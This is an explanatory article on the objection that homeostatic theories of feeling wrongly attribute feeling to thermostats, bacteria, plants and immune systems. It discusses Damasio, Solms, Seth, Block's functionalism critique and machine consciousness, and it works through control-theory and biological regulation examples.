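# The overgeneration objection to homeostatic theories of feeling

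## Theories that explain feeling by homeostasis

According to homeostatic theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, feelings such as hunger, pain and well-being exist because of, or consist in, a system's regulation of its own condition. The best-known versions come from the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio, Mark Solms and Anil Seth. Evan Thompson and other enactivist philosophers defend a related view of life and value. Closer to Truth's overview of these theories, *Homeostatic & Affective*, also includes those of Jaak Panksepp and Karl Friston.

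A theory overgenerates if it attributes a property to things that plainly seem to lack it. Critics say homeostatic theories of feeling overgenerate because bacteria, plants, immune systems and thermostats also regulate something, and few people believe that a thermostat feels cold.

### Regulation, sensing and feeling

Homeostasis means keeping a variable within limits by detecting and correcting departures from them. According to *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative*, Walter Cannon coined the word for the processes by which organisms keep certain vital quantities relatively steady. For example, children and adults at rest typically keep their core temperature (the temperature of the brain, heart, lungs and other deep organs) between 36.5 and 37.5 °C while the temperature around them changes.

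*Thermoregulatory Dysfunction in Parkinson's Disease* describes how the body regulates its temperature. Nerve endings in the skin and internal organs respond to temperature and send signals to the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, which combines them with readings from its own temperature sensors. When the body is too warm, the hypothalamus sends more blood to the skin and starts the sweat glands to release heat. When the body is too cold, it does the reverse, and also makes brown fat burn and the muscles shiver. These responses die down as the temperature returns to its range. This is negative feedback, in which a measured error, here a departure from that range, triggers a change that reduces the error. People also regulate their temperature voluntarily, such as by seeking shade or putting on a coat.

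Allostasis, a term that Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced in 1988, is regulation that acts ahead of an expected need rather than in response to an error. *Stratodynamics* gives the examples of the hormone cortisol, which rises before a person wakes, and insulin, whose release can start at the sight or smell of food, before any sugar reaches the blood. Temperature control is also partly anticipatory. Cold air affects the skin before the core, and *Functional links between thermoregulation and sleep in children* attributes pre-emptive responses to this outer shell. These responses accompany feedback from the core.

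Interoception, the nervous system's sensing of the inside of the body, is not the same as feeling. *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* distinguishes signals that people can consciously perceive, such as a racing heart or laboured breathing, from signals that operate outside awareness, such as the acidity of the blood. The body can therefore detect and correct a change without the person feeling anything.

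Valence is the goodness or badness of a state for the system in that state. A core temperature of 40 °C, for example, is bad for a person. An affect is a state that has valence, whether or not anyone feels it. A feeling is an affect that there is something it is like to have. This phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings.

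Writers use these words differently. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, notes that nineteenth-century physiologists applied "sentient" to any surface that responds to a stimulus, but rejects that usage because responding is not the same as feeling. Thompson also uses "valence" only for pleasantness and unpleasantness, which is narrower than the definition above. Seth avoids the word "sentience" because some scientists still use it to mean only responsiveness.

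### Four accounts

Damasio holds that feelings are mental experiences of the body's state. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, count hunger, thirst, pain, malaise and well-being among the "homeostatic feelings". Each of these informs an organism that it is faring well or badly and inclines it towards a remedy, such as food or safety. They trace such feelings to the unusual anatomy of the nerve fibres that carry signals from the viscera. These fibres have little or no insulation, and parts of the pathway lie outside the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood, so chemicals in the body act on the nerves directly. Lundh (2025), in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of Damasio's 2021 book of that name, describes being, feeling and knowing as three successive stages of evolution. Homeostasis belongs to the first stage, which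 began with the earliest cells some 3.8 billion years ago. Feeling came later, since in Damasio's view it requires a nervous system.

In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, Solms (2021), a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, describes affect as a form of homeostasis in which moving away from the body's preferred state feels unpleasant and moving back toward it feels pleasant. Many corrections need no feeling, because reflexes and instincts handle the situations that natural selection has prepared them for. Breathing, for instance, normally keeps oxygen and carbon dioxide in balance without anyone noticing. On Solms's account, feeling guides choices when reflexes and instincts are not enough. His example is a person in a burning building that is filling with carbon dioxide. No reflex specifies which way to turn, but the sense of suffocation grows or fades as the supply of oxygen falls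 or rises, so the person can try one direction and change course if the feeling gets worse.

An organism cannot act on all its needs at once, and it feels only those that have priority at the moment. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, give the example of a lecturer whose bladder fills during a long lecture but who feels the need to urinate only at the end, when relief is available, unless the need becomes acute sooner. Solms looks for feeling in systems that have to rank several distinct needs, and does not think that every homeostat feels.

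Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception on which the brain predicts its sensory signals, compares the predictions with the signals that arrive, and revises the predictions to reduce the error. An organism can also reduce the error by acting to make its sensory input match the predictions of its internal model. Active inference is the theory that organisms do this. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth extends this account to the inside of the body. Predictions about the outside world serve mainly to establish what is there, but predictions about the body serve mainly to control it, and they can work as targets. If the brain predicts a core temperature of 37 °C and the signals indicate 36 °C, revising the prediction would remove the error but leave the body cold, whereas shivering removes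 the error by warming the body.

Seth uses this contrast to explain why emotion and vision differ as experiences. We see objects laid out in space, which fits predictions that serve discovery, while emotional experience is above all of things going well or badly, which fits predictions that serve control. The experience of being a self depends on the same bodily predictions, and Seth suggests that beneath it there may be a shapeless feeling of being alive. Seth also defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

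Enactivists start with life itself. *Living Ways of Sense Making* (Thompson, 2011) describes living beings as bringing forth significance in their dealings with their surroundings. The argument is based on autopoiesis, a system's continuous production of its own parts and boundary. The chemical reactions inside a cell build its membrane, which holds those reactions together. These processes are precarious, meaning they would run down without the cell they help to sustain. To stay alive, a cell has to respond differently to conditions that bring it closer to breakdown and conditions that take it further away. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell, and in this sense living creates value. Francisco Varela, the biologist who founded the school, called this process sense-making.

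Thompson is more cautious than some predecessors about whether the cell also feels the value. The philosopher Hans Jonas, and later Varela with Andreas Weber, wrote that even the simplest organisms have a subjective point of view. Thompson objects that they never explain why responding to value should involve feeling it. There is a plausible case for biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, but Thompson finds the case inconclusive. The enactive account is thus a theory of valence and needs a further premise to be a theory of feeling.

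The four accounts also differ in how closely they tie feeling to regulation. Solms comes closest to identifying feeling with a certain kind of homeostasis. Damasio treats feeling as a late addition to homeostasis, which operated without it for most of the history of life. Seth argues first that human experience makes sense only in light of our nature as self-maintaining organisms, and presents the claim that consciousness requires life as a further step. A looser tie makes it easier to deny that bacteria feel, but it leaves more to explain, since something other than regulation must then account for the difference between a body that corrects its temperature and a body that feels hot.

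### Why link feeling with regulation

These theories are appealing largely because they offer an account of valence, the goodness or badness of an experience, which theories of consciousness modelled on vision do little to explain. Homeostatic theories judge good and bad by what an animal needs to survive, so a shortage of oxygen is bad for an animal that will die of it. Solms and colleagues support this account with an old thought experiment, in which one person's experience of red is the same as another's experience of green and nobody could tell from their behaviour. They argue that pleasure and pain could not be swapped without changing behaviour, because a creature that enjoyed what damages it would make choices that prevent its long-term survival. They concede in a footnote that this argument limits only what an affect can be like if it is conscious, so it does not show that the affect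 had to be conscious.

The theories also explain what feelings are for. An animal that can register how it is faring can explore, notice which of its actions help, and remember them for next time. According to Cooperman's *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (2026), Damasio argues in his 2026 book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, that we could not act on homeostatic feelings unless they were conscious. Taken literally, this is too strong, since sweating and shivering respond to bodily needs without a feeling to prompt them. The claim is more plausible for deliberate action in unfamiliar circumstances. Even there, Solms allows that some unconscious mechanism might have done the same job. He compares feelings to legs, which are what we have for getting about even though other ways exist.

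Feelings also tend to match needs. Hunger goes with a lack of food, thirst with a lack of water, and air hunger with a build-up of carbon dioxide. Solms and colleagues suggest that these feelings differ in quality because an animal has to track each need separately. In their example, an animal in a fire that added eight-tenths of overheating to eight-tenths of suffocation and acted on the total might escape the flames but die from lack of air. The match between feelings and needs is loose, however. Cocaine and morphine give pleasure without providing nourishment, and blood acidity is vital but has no feeling of its own. An evolutionary account can accommodate both facts if its claim is only that feelings track needs often enough to be useful.

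Evidence from neurology also supports these theories. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) locates the mechanism of affect in the upper brainstem, an old part of the brain where many signals about bodily need converge. Very small injuries there can cause coma, whereas children born with almost no cerebral cortex are awake and respond to events with apparent emotion. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five such children and their families in 2004 and saw the children smile, laugh, fuss and cry in ways that suited the occasion. These findings count against the view that feeling requires a cortex, although an observer still has to infer the feeling from the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that regulation produces feeling, because a region can be indispensable to consciousness and also take part in homeostasis without its role in homeostasis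 explaining its role in consciousness.

Solms also has a more direct argument. We can perceive and learn without being aware of it, so explaining perception or learning leaves open why either should be conscious. Solms argues that a feeling, by contrast, has to be felt, so if feeling is a homeostatic function, explaining that function should explain why there is something it is like to have it. But the premise that feelings are felt is true by definition, so it cannot settle whether a particular regulatory state is a feeling or an unfelt affect. Much of the human body's regulation is unfelt. Errors, corrections and conditions that favour or threaten survival also occur in organisms with no brain, and a thermostat has at least the errors and corrections. Anyone who explains feeling by homeostasis therefore has to say which self-regulating systems feel.

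## The objection as an argument, and what would answer it

The overgeneration objection consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Homeostasis is sufficient for feeling, so every system that regulates itself homeostatically feels.
2. Bacteria, plants, immune systems and thermostats regulate themselves homeostatically.
3. At least one of these systems does not feel.

Therefore, premise 1 is false.

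The argument is valid. If premises 1 and 2 were both true, all four kinds of system would feel, which contradicts premise 3. One counterexample is enough, because premise 1 covers every homeostatic system. But a counterexample has to be homeostatic (premise 2) and also lack feeling (premise 3), and the examples differ in how clearly they meet both conditions. Almost everyone agrees that a thermostat does not feel, but it regulates the temperature of a room rather than its own, so a defender can question whether it is homeostatic in the relevant sense. A bacterium clearly regulates its own condition, but it is less obvious that it feels nothing.

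One reply is to deny premise 3 and accept that simple systems feel. Biopsychism attributes feeling to bacteria and plants because they are alive, but it does not cover thermostats. A biopsychist who also accepts premise 1 must either grant that thermostats feel or deny that they regulate themselves. Immune systems are also a difficult case for biopsychism, since they consist largely of living cells but are not organisms.

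Denying premise 2 achieves less than it seems to, because it in effect adds a further condition that self-regulating systems must meet to feel. Suppose a defender defines homeostasis so that only systems that keep themselves alive have it. The thermostat no longer counts, but premise 1 uses the same word, so it too now applies only to those systems.

Most defenders openly give up premise 1 and claim instead that homeostasis is sufficient for feeling when some further condition holds. Damasio requires a nervous system, and Solms requires a system that ranks several needs. The objection still matters to them because a critic can repeat it against the stronger condition. A device that ranked several needs and plainly felt nothing would damage Solms's theory as much as the thermostat damages premise 1.

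A defender can also give up premise 1 without replacing it, by claiming only that homeostasis is necessary for feeling. This is close to Seth's position.

### Too liberal or too chauvinist

Philosophers debated overgeneration well before the current homeostatic theories appeared. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block (1978) criticised functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role: which inputs and other mental states produce it, and which behaviour and further mental states it produces. He called a theory liberal if it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them, which is overgeneration, and chauvinist if it withholds them from things that have them. He argued that functionalism cannot avoid both faults.

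In Block's best-known example, each of the billion people then living in China receives a two-way radio. For an hour, they control an artificial body by passing signals to one another, and together they reproduce the functional organisation of one human mind. Functionalism implies that the whole system has experiences, which Block thought doubtful. A simpler example, closer to the thermostat, uses a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states connected in the right way. The machine would fit the theory's description of something in pain without feeling any pain.

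The dilemma is clearest when functionalists try to specify a mind's inputs and outputs. If any inputs and outputs are allowed, a wealthy enough person could manipulate Bolivia's economy until it had the same structure as a mind, but Block took it as given that Bolivia's economy has no mental states. If the inputs and outputs have to be nerve impulses, nothing without neurons can have a mind.

Homeostatic theories face a similar choice about which regulated variables count. If any variable counts, a central bank that adjusts interest rates to keep inflation near a target is homeostatic. If the variable has to be something like the level of oxygen in the blood, a creature without blood cannot feel, however strong the other evidence that it suffers.

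Block also considered what happens when a theorist rules out a counterexample by stipulation. Hilary Putnam, who proposed that pain is a functional state, stipulated that nothing capable of pain can divide into parts that each have the relevant kind of organisation, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single subject of pain. In reply, Block imagined a region of space where tiny people fly tiny spaceships in formations that behave exactly like our atoms. A settler who ate and breathed this material would, over a few years, come to consist mostly of it. The settler's synapses would work as before, so there is no reason to think that the settler would stop feeling pain, yet even a carefully reworded version of Putnam's rule implies that they would. A restriction on homeostasis is open to the same criticism if its only merit is that it excludes thermostats. Its defender needs a reason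 to connect the extra condition with feeling.

### What supports premise 3

Premise 3 rests largely on intuition, and Block was wary of relying on intuition alone. People once found it obvious that the Earth does not move. Intuitions about which physical things can have experiences are especially suspect, because a lump of grey tissue seems no better suited to having them than a crowd of little men. Brains differ in that we have them and know that we have experiences. We have no comparable evidence about thermostats. That is a good reason not to credit them with feeling, but it does not prove that they lack it.

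Block therefore relied on a more cautious principle. We should not accept a doctrine if it has an absurd consequence that we have no independent reason to believe, if nobody can explain the absurdity away, and if there is no good reason to believe the doctrine. Homeostatic theories have some support, including their account of valence, the rough match between feelings and needs, and the effects of brainstem injuries. But this support comes from humans and other animals with brains, and would be just as strong if regulation produced feeling only in them. It is evidence for a link between regulation and feeling, but hardly bears on whether regulation is always enough to produce feeling. So Block's principle still counts against premise 1, though not against more modest homeostatic theories.

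Even if we can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning feeling, as a critic might point out, it doesn't follow that the thermostat feels nothing. If neuroscientists could trace every step from a burnt finger to a cry, their account might not mention feeling either, but nobody would conclude that the burn didn't hurt.

Unfelt regulation in people, such as the control of blood acidity, is better evidence because people can report what they feel. It refutes the claim that a person feels all of their own homeostatic regulation. It does not quite establish premise 3, since a defender could suppose that the part of the body that does the regulating has its own feeling, which the person cannot report. Nothing a person says or does supports this, so the defender has the burden of proof.

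A critic could instead appeal to a theory of consciousness that requires a nervous system. Premise 3 would then follow for all four examples, given that an immune system is not itself the subject that has the nervous system. But the case against homeostatic theories would be only as strong as the rival theory. Block raised a similar problem about a "universal psychology" that would cover every creature with a mind. Psychologists would have to decide which creatures to study before they had the theory, and if they used another theory to decide, they might as well adopt that one. Sciences usually start from cases that seem clear and use the resulting theory to settle some of the others. People clearly have feelings and thermostats clearly do not. Bacteria and plants are less clear, so a homeostatic theory is not refuted just because it implies that they feel.

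Block described the argument about inputs and outputs as a burden-of-proof argument, and the overgeneration objection is most convincing when read the same way. On that reading, anyone who claims that homeostasis is sufficient for feeling has to explain why thermostats are not counterexamples.

Other theories of consciousness have the same task. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes a "Problem of Minimal Instantiation", in which very small artificial systems seem to meet the criteria of most theories, although people would generally regard those systems as nonconscious. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's local recurrence theory, for instance, visual experience arises when signals interact in loops within the sensory areas of the brain. Computers run loops constantly, and Schwitzgebel asks whether a laptop is conscious whenever it does. Presumably consciousness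 requires enough recurrence of the right type, but the theory's supporters have not yet specified how much or which type. A critic therefore cannot use overgeneration to favour a rival theory without checking whether the rival overgenerates too.

### What it means for homeostasis to ground feeling

The claim that homeostasis grounds feeling is ambiguous. It can mean that homeostasis is sufficient for feeling, that it is necessary, or only that it is part of what explains feeling in the creatures that have it. These claims are independent of one another. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a wood fire but not sufficient for one. A dry summer may help explain a forest fire without being either necessary or sufficient, since most dry forests do not burn and some damp ones do.

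The overgeneration objection applies only to the claim that homeostasis is sufficient for feeling. A thermostat that feels nothing is a counterexample to that claim, but it is compatible with homeostasis being necessary for feeling. A counterexample to necessity would have to be something that feels without regulating itself, such as a sentient computer program with nothing to maintain, if there could be one.

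Seth makes an explanatory claim about human experience and also claims that life is necessary for consciousness, a view he calls biological naturalism. Since living things regulate themselves, the second claim in effect makes homeostasis necessary too. Seth considers the explanatory claim easier to defend, although it depends on accepting predictive processing. John Searle introduced the term "biological naturalism" for a different view, that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's biology, but Seth's usage is now common.

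Biological naturalism and biopsychism are easy to confuse because both connect mind with life. Biopsychism is the view that life is sufficient for sentience, which implies that bacteria and plants feel but leaves open whether a lifeless machine could. According to biological naturalism, life is necessary for consciousness, so a lifeless machine is not conscious, though bacteria may or may not be. The two views are compatible, and together they imply that all living things feel and nothing else does. Seth, who compares life without consciousness to wind without a storm, does not endorse biopsychism.

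This position avoids the objection, but a merely necessary condition is not enough to identify which living things feel. People, octopuses, flies, tomato plants and bacteria are all alive, so biological naturalism excludes none of them and gives no positive reason to include any of them. Seth recognises that this raises the question of what separates conscious from non-conscious living things, but writes, "I will not address this here". Seth suggests only that some forms of life may not need to combine several kinds of bodily and environmental signals to survive. If Seth or anyone else developed this suggestion into a sufficient condition, critics could look for unfeeling systems that meet it, and the objection would apply again.

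Postponing the question is reasonable. Seth points out that many theories describe how consciousness works where we already believe it exists, without proposing conditions sufficient for consciousness in any system. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure, is an exception, and critics often object that it attributes consciousness to very simple networks. But a theory that postpones the question cannot claim to have explained why some self-regulating systems feel and others do not.

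Biological naturalists also disagree about which feature of life matters. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of the view but thinks its ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a mistake.

### Excluded, undecided and admitted

A theory's implications for machines also depend on whether its condition for feeling is necessary or sufficient. If the condition is necessary, a machine that doesn't meet it cannot feel, and if it is sufficient, any machine that meets it feels. Otherwise the theory leaves open whether the machine feels.

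| The condition is | A machine that meets it is | A machine that cannot meet it is |
|---|---|---|
| necessary only | undecided | excluded |
| sufficient only | admitted | undecided |
| both necessary and sufficient | admitted | excluded |
| only part of the explanation | undecided | undecided |

Defenders of homeostatic theories can easily make the mistake of using a merely sufficient condition for feeling to rule systems out. Suppose that ranking several bodily needs is sufficient for feeling. A chatbot has no such needs, but it does not follow that it feels nothing, because there may be other ways to feel. To exclude the chatbot, a defender has to show that ranking needs is also necessary for feeling.

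A necessary condition for consciousness does not by itself exclude machines, because they might meet it. Schwitzgebel points out that anyone who argues against conscious AI from a feature of life such as homeostasis or autopoiesis (self-production) has to show both that consciousness requires the feature and that no AI system in the near future could have it. He doubts both claims for autopoiesis. He thinks defenders of the link between autopoiesis and consciousness have explained its attractions without giving a sustained argument that systems lacking autopoiesis could not be conscious. He also describes a solar-powered robot that seeks out energy, detects and replaces its defective parts, and repairs cracks in its shell. It would not rebuild itself chemically as a cell does, but he thinks it would meet the minimal criteria for autopoiesis.

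Seth sets a higher standard. He allows that a robot with a physical body to maintain could have real homeostasis and allostasis but not autopoiesis. If so, requiring homeostasis excludes software that regulates nothing but not such a robot, while requiring autopoiesis excludes both. Requiring life excludes every machine that is not alive, but Seth does not insist that living things must contain carbon, so an artificial system could perhaps qualify. Whether it feels would still be undecided, as with a bacterium, because Seth does not claim that being alive is enough for feeling.

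In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner doubts that the exclusion of machines will last. Many of the properties that Seth associates with life seem, for now, to belong only to living things, but engineers already use predictive processing in AI, and some are building chips whose activity varies continuously in time, as a neuron's does. On Kleiner's view, biological naturalists must either choose properties that machines may soon share or keep switching to whatever properties machines still lack. The second option would be as arbitrary as Putnam's rule about the bees.

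Kleiner infers that a biological naturalist theory built on one of these properties implies that suitably designed AI systems are conscious. That follows only if the property is sufficient for consciousness. If it is merely necessary, the theory rules out machines that lack it but leaves open whether machines that have it are conscious.

### A theory that accepts the bacterium

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, proposes a necessary and sufficient condition for there being a subject of experience, and discusses its consequences under the name "overgeneration challenge". Khadangi argues that any theory based on causation, persistence, feedback or self-maintenance faces this challenge, because thermostats persist, bacteria regulate themselves, databases preserve their history and corporations are affected by their earlier decisions. Khadangi's theory is about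 whether there is a subject at all, rather than whether anything feels good or bad to it. It is therefore not strictly a homeostatic theory of feeling, but it has to deal with the same examples.

According to this theory, a subject exists where the choices of one continuous physical process affect its later choices. The process must itself settle which of several possible paths it takes, and the consequences must remain part of the same unbroken causal history. A copy does not share that history, even if it contains the same information.

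A conventional thermostat fails Khadangi's test because switching the heating on or off need not alter the mechanism that will make the next switch. An equivalent unit could replace it without interrupting any accumulated history. A bacterium may well pass, and if it does, Khadangi accepts that it is a minimal subject of experience, though one without language, reflection or anything like human suffering. Khadangi would add a threshold of complexity only if independent evidence supported one, not merely to exclude bacteria.

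If we know a machine's causal organisation, the theory determines whether it is a subject. Khadangi excludes a chatbot if its processes are replaceable, outside software maintains its memory, and its choices do not lastingly change how it makes later ones. A machine that met the full condition would be a subject, regardless of its material or how limited its intelligence was.

Khadangi also allows that one organism could contain several subjects, if each would still meet the condition with its causal links to the others cut. An immune system that passed this test would be a subject in addition to the person it protects. Khadangi calls this a risky prediction. If biologists found many such systems in a body that other evidence suggested had only one subject, that would count against the claim that the condition is sufficient.

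The claim that the condition is sufficient for experience is the least secure part of the theory. Khadangi describes a "liability zombie", a system that meets the whole condition but has no experiences. The theory implies that no such system exists, but Khadangi presents this as a conjecture that the formal account cannot prove. Khadangi also reports experiments on language models, which show that researchers can measure some of the causal relations involved but provide no evidence that anything with those relations has experiences. Someone who is confident that bacteria have no experiences could therefore reject the claim of sufficiency and still use the condition to identify systems that might have experiences.

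## How thermostats, bacteria, plants, immune systems and unfelt reflexes regulate

Whether premise 2 of the objection is true of a system depends on what the system senses, what it compares the reading with, and what it changes in response. Whether a restriction works depends on the same details, because a restriction excludes only systems that lack the feature it requires.

### Thermostats and integral feedback

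An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals, which bends as it warms because one metal expands more than the other. At the set point, the temperature the householder has chosen, the strip breaks an electrical contact and turns off the heating. Turning the dial changes the set point by moving the contact. The comparison between the room's temperature and the set point is only a matter of whether the strip touches the contact.

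Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and turns the heating on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. Without this gap, the heating would switch on and off every few seconds. If the room loses 1 °C an hour to the cold outside and the heating adds 3 °C an hour, the room warms by a net 2 °C an hour. It takes 30 minutes to warm from 19.5 °C to 20.5 °C and an hour to cool again, so the heating is on for a third of each cycle. A Pearson textbook on control engineering uses a similar cycle to introduce the parts of a feedback system. If the weather turns colder and the room loses 1.5 °C an hour, warming and cooling take 40 minutes each, and the heating is on for half of the time. The thermostat makes this adjustment by measuring only the room's temperature.

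*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematical definition of regulation to a thermostat, which regulates a room, and an animal, which regulates itself. It treats a regulator and its surroundings as two systems whose states change together, and marks out a "good set" of joint states. The regulator is good if the good set contains a group of states that the pair never leaves once in it. For a thermostat, the good set might contain every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C, and for an animal, every state in which its own body is at a suitable temperature.

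On this view, an observer supplies the good set, which is not a physical property of either system. The observer might be an engineer who wants a robot to do something or a biologist with a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive valence from regulation alone, because whether a state is bad for an animal should not depend on who is watching it. Homeostatic theorists have to explain what makes some states good for the system itself, and they usually answer that the system needs those states to survive.

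Requiring only that a system regulate its own condition would not help much, because a laptop does this and hardly anyone concludes that it feels heat. The laptop measures its processor's temperature, runs its fan faster when the processor gets hot, and shuts down before the heat damages it.

A heater that can only be on or off keeps the room near 20 °C but can't hold it at exactly that temperature. A heater with variable output can keep the temperature closer to 20 °C. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, describe a controller that combines three terms. The first depends on the present error, the second on accumulated past error, and the third on how fast the error is changing, which roughly predicts future error.

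Using the first term alone, known as proportional control, leaves a permanent error. Suppose it is 10 °C outside and each unit of heating makes the room 1 °C warmer than that, so reaching 20 °C takes 10 units. If the controller supplies one unit per degree of error, the room settles at 15 °C, because the 5 °C error produces the 5 units needed to keep it there. At 20 °C there would be no error, so the heater would be off and the room would cool. Supplying more units per degree, which means using a higher gain, reduces the error to 3.3 °C with two units and 1.7 °C with five. Åström and Murray give an example with the same proportions, in which gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 of the intended change. In their example, the output also swings more as the gain rises, and the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

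Integral feedback, the second term, removes the error. If T is the temperature of the room, T* the set point, u the heater's output and k a positive constant, the rule is:

du/dt = k(T* − T)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the output changes. The output rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. It can stay constant only if T equals T*, so if the room and the heater settle, the room will be at exactly the set point. The output at any moment is the initial output plus k times the integral, or running total, of all the errors so far, and in this sense it is a simple memory of them.

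Suppose that k is 0.1 units per degree per minute and that the room responds to the heater at once. Starting at 10 °C, the room reaches 16.3 °C after 10 minutes and 19.5 °C after 30, and keeps approaching 20 °C. If the temperature outside then drops to 5 °C, the output rises from 10 units to 15 and the room returns to 20 °C, even though the controller has no outdoor thermometer. Åström and Murray prove that the error is zero in any system that reaches a steady state under integral control, however complicated its response. The system does not reach a steady state if the heater cannot supply more than 12 units, because the room stays at 17 °C and the calculated output keeps rising.

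### Bacteria

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses integral feedback as it searches for food. It swims in smooth runs separated by tumbles, which turn it in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it swims for longer towards the source than away from it. This behaviour is called chemotaxis. If the concentration rises suddenly and then stays constant, the bacterium tumbles less at first but soon returns to its usual rate. This adaptation lets it respond to further changes whether the attractant is scarce or plentiful. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, set out to explain how the bacterium adapts so precisely.

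*Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a bacterium responds to an attractant. The attractant binds to receptors in the cell membrane, which change shape and suppress CheA, an enzyme that normally adds phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached binds to the motors that turn the flagella and makes the bacterium tumble, so suppressing CheA reduces tumbling. Two other enzymes, CheR and CheB, adjust the receptors more slowly. CheR attaches chemical tags called methyl groups, which make the receptors more active, and CheB removes them. In the standard model, CheR works only on inactive receptors and CheB only on active ones.

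Let a be the activity of the receptors on a scale from 0 to 1, m their level of methylation, and kR and kB the rates at which the two enzymes work. The model is then:

dm/dt = kR(1 − a) − kB·a

This can be rearranged as:

dm/dt = (kR + kB)(a* − a), where a* = kR/(kR + kB)

The equation has the same form as the rule for the heater, with activity in place of temperature, methylation in place of the heater's output, and a* in place of the set point. If kR is 1 and kB is 2, for example, a* is one third. When an attractant cuts the activity to 0.1, methylation rises, at a rate of 0.7 at first and then ever more slowly, until the activity is back at one third. The attractant's concentration does not appear in the equation, so the activity returns to one third whatever the concentration is, although the amount of methylation needed to restore it differs.

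The set point of one third results from the relative rates of the two enzymes and isn't stored anywhere in the cell. A cell with more CheR has a higher set point. Barkai and Leibler randomly doubled or halved all the biochemical parameters of a more detailed model with the same basic property. Over 80 per cent of the altered models still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation, although the time they took to adapt varied widely. Alon, Surette and colleagues confirmed the prediction in living bacteria by changing the amounts of the proteins. The bacteria's steady behaviour and adaptation time varied greatly, but the precision of their adaptation did not. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that integral feedback is built into Barkai and Leibler's model. They argued that any system that adapts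 perfectly despite such variation needs some form of it.

Like the heater, the bacterium can reach its limit, because each receptor has only four or five sites for methyl groups. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (2014), Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues found that adaptation becomes less precise as the concentration of attractant rises, probably because the sites fill up. In their simulations, moderate imprecision hardly slowed the bacteria's progress towards an attractant but made it harder for them to gather exactly where it was most concentrated. Adaptation to the amino acids serine and cysteine fails at roughly the concentrations that slow the bacteria's growth, so the failure might help them by keeping them away from a harmful dose.

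Chemotaxis shows that a single cell can have the control structure that engineers value, but it is not the best example of homeostasis. The bacterium holds the activity of a signalling pathway steady, which keeps its sensors working across a wide range of conditions, much as a camera adjusts its exposure.

The acidity of the cell's interior is a better example. On the pH scale, lower numbers are more acidic. According to *Comparison of Escherichia coli surface attachment methods for single-cell microscopy*, *E. coli* can survive in surroundings from about pH 2, as in the human stomach, to about pH 9, while keeping its interior between about 7 and 8. In an experiment in *Rapid acid treatment of Escherichia coli*, hydrochloric acid lowered the pH of the liquid around the bacteria from 7.6 to 5.5. The pH inside the cells fell to about 6.4 within 5 seconds and started to recover about 4 seconds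 later. After 10 minutes it was between 7.5 and 7.7. The bacteria had corrected a condition that their own enzymes and energy supply depend on. Premise 2 is therefore true of bacteria, even if homeostasis must concern a system's own survival.

### Plants

Plants regulate their water partly through stomata, tiny pores in their leaves that let in carbon dioxide for photosynthesis but also let out water vapour. Each pore lies between two guard cells, which bow apart and open it when swollen with water and close it when they go slack.

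In a drought, the plant accumulates a hormone called abscisic acid. *Guard cell signal transduction mechanisms controlling stomatal movements* describes how transport proteins move the hormone out of the plant's vascular tissue and into the guard cells. When water is plentiful, enzymes called PP2C phosphatases keep another enzyme, OST1, inactive. During drought, abscisic acid binds to receptors that then block the phosphatases, so OST1 can act.

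*Engineering Drought-Responsive ABA Signaling* explains that OST1 activates channels that let negatively charged ions out of the guard cell. *Molecular Mechanisms and Experimental Strategies for Understanding Plant Drought Response* describes how the loss of these ions (chloride, nitrate and malate) changes the voltage across the cell membrane, which opens a second set of channels that let potassium flow out. Water follows the lost salts, the guard cells shrink and the pore closes. The pore opens when a pump in the membrane pushes hydrogen ions out of the guard cells. The resulting voltage draws other ions in, and the cells take up water and swell.

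Closing the pores is negative feedback, because it slows the water loss that caused them to close. The comparison with a set point is harder to locate than in a thermostat. *Transcriptome Dynamics Provide Insight into the Mechanisms Underlying Cucumber Stomatal Movement* describes the phosphatases as inhibiting OST1 while abscisic acid is below a threshold. This threshold is the nearest thing to a set point, but it does not correspond to one correct pore size, since the pores also respond to light and carbon dioxide. The response is also not confined to the guard cells, because abscisic acid acts on other cells in the leaf that in turn influence the pores.

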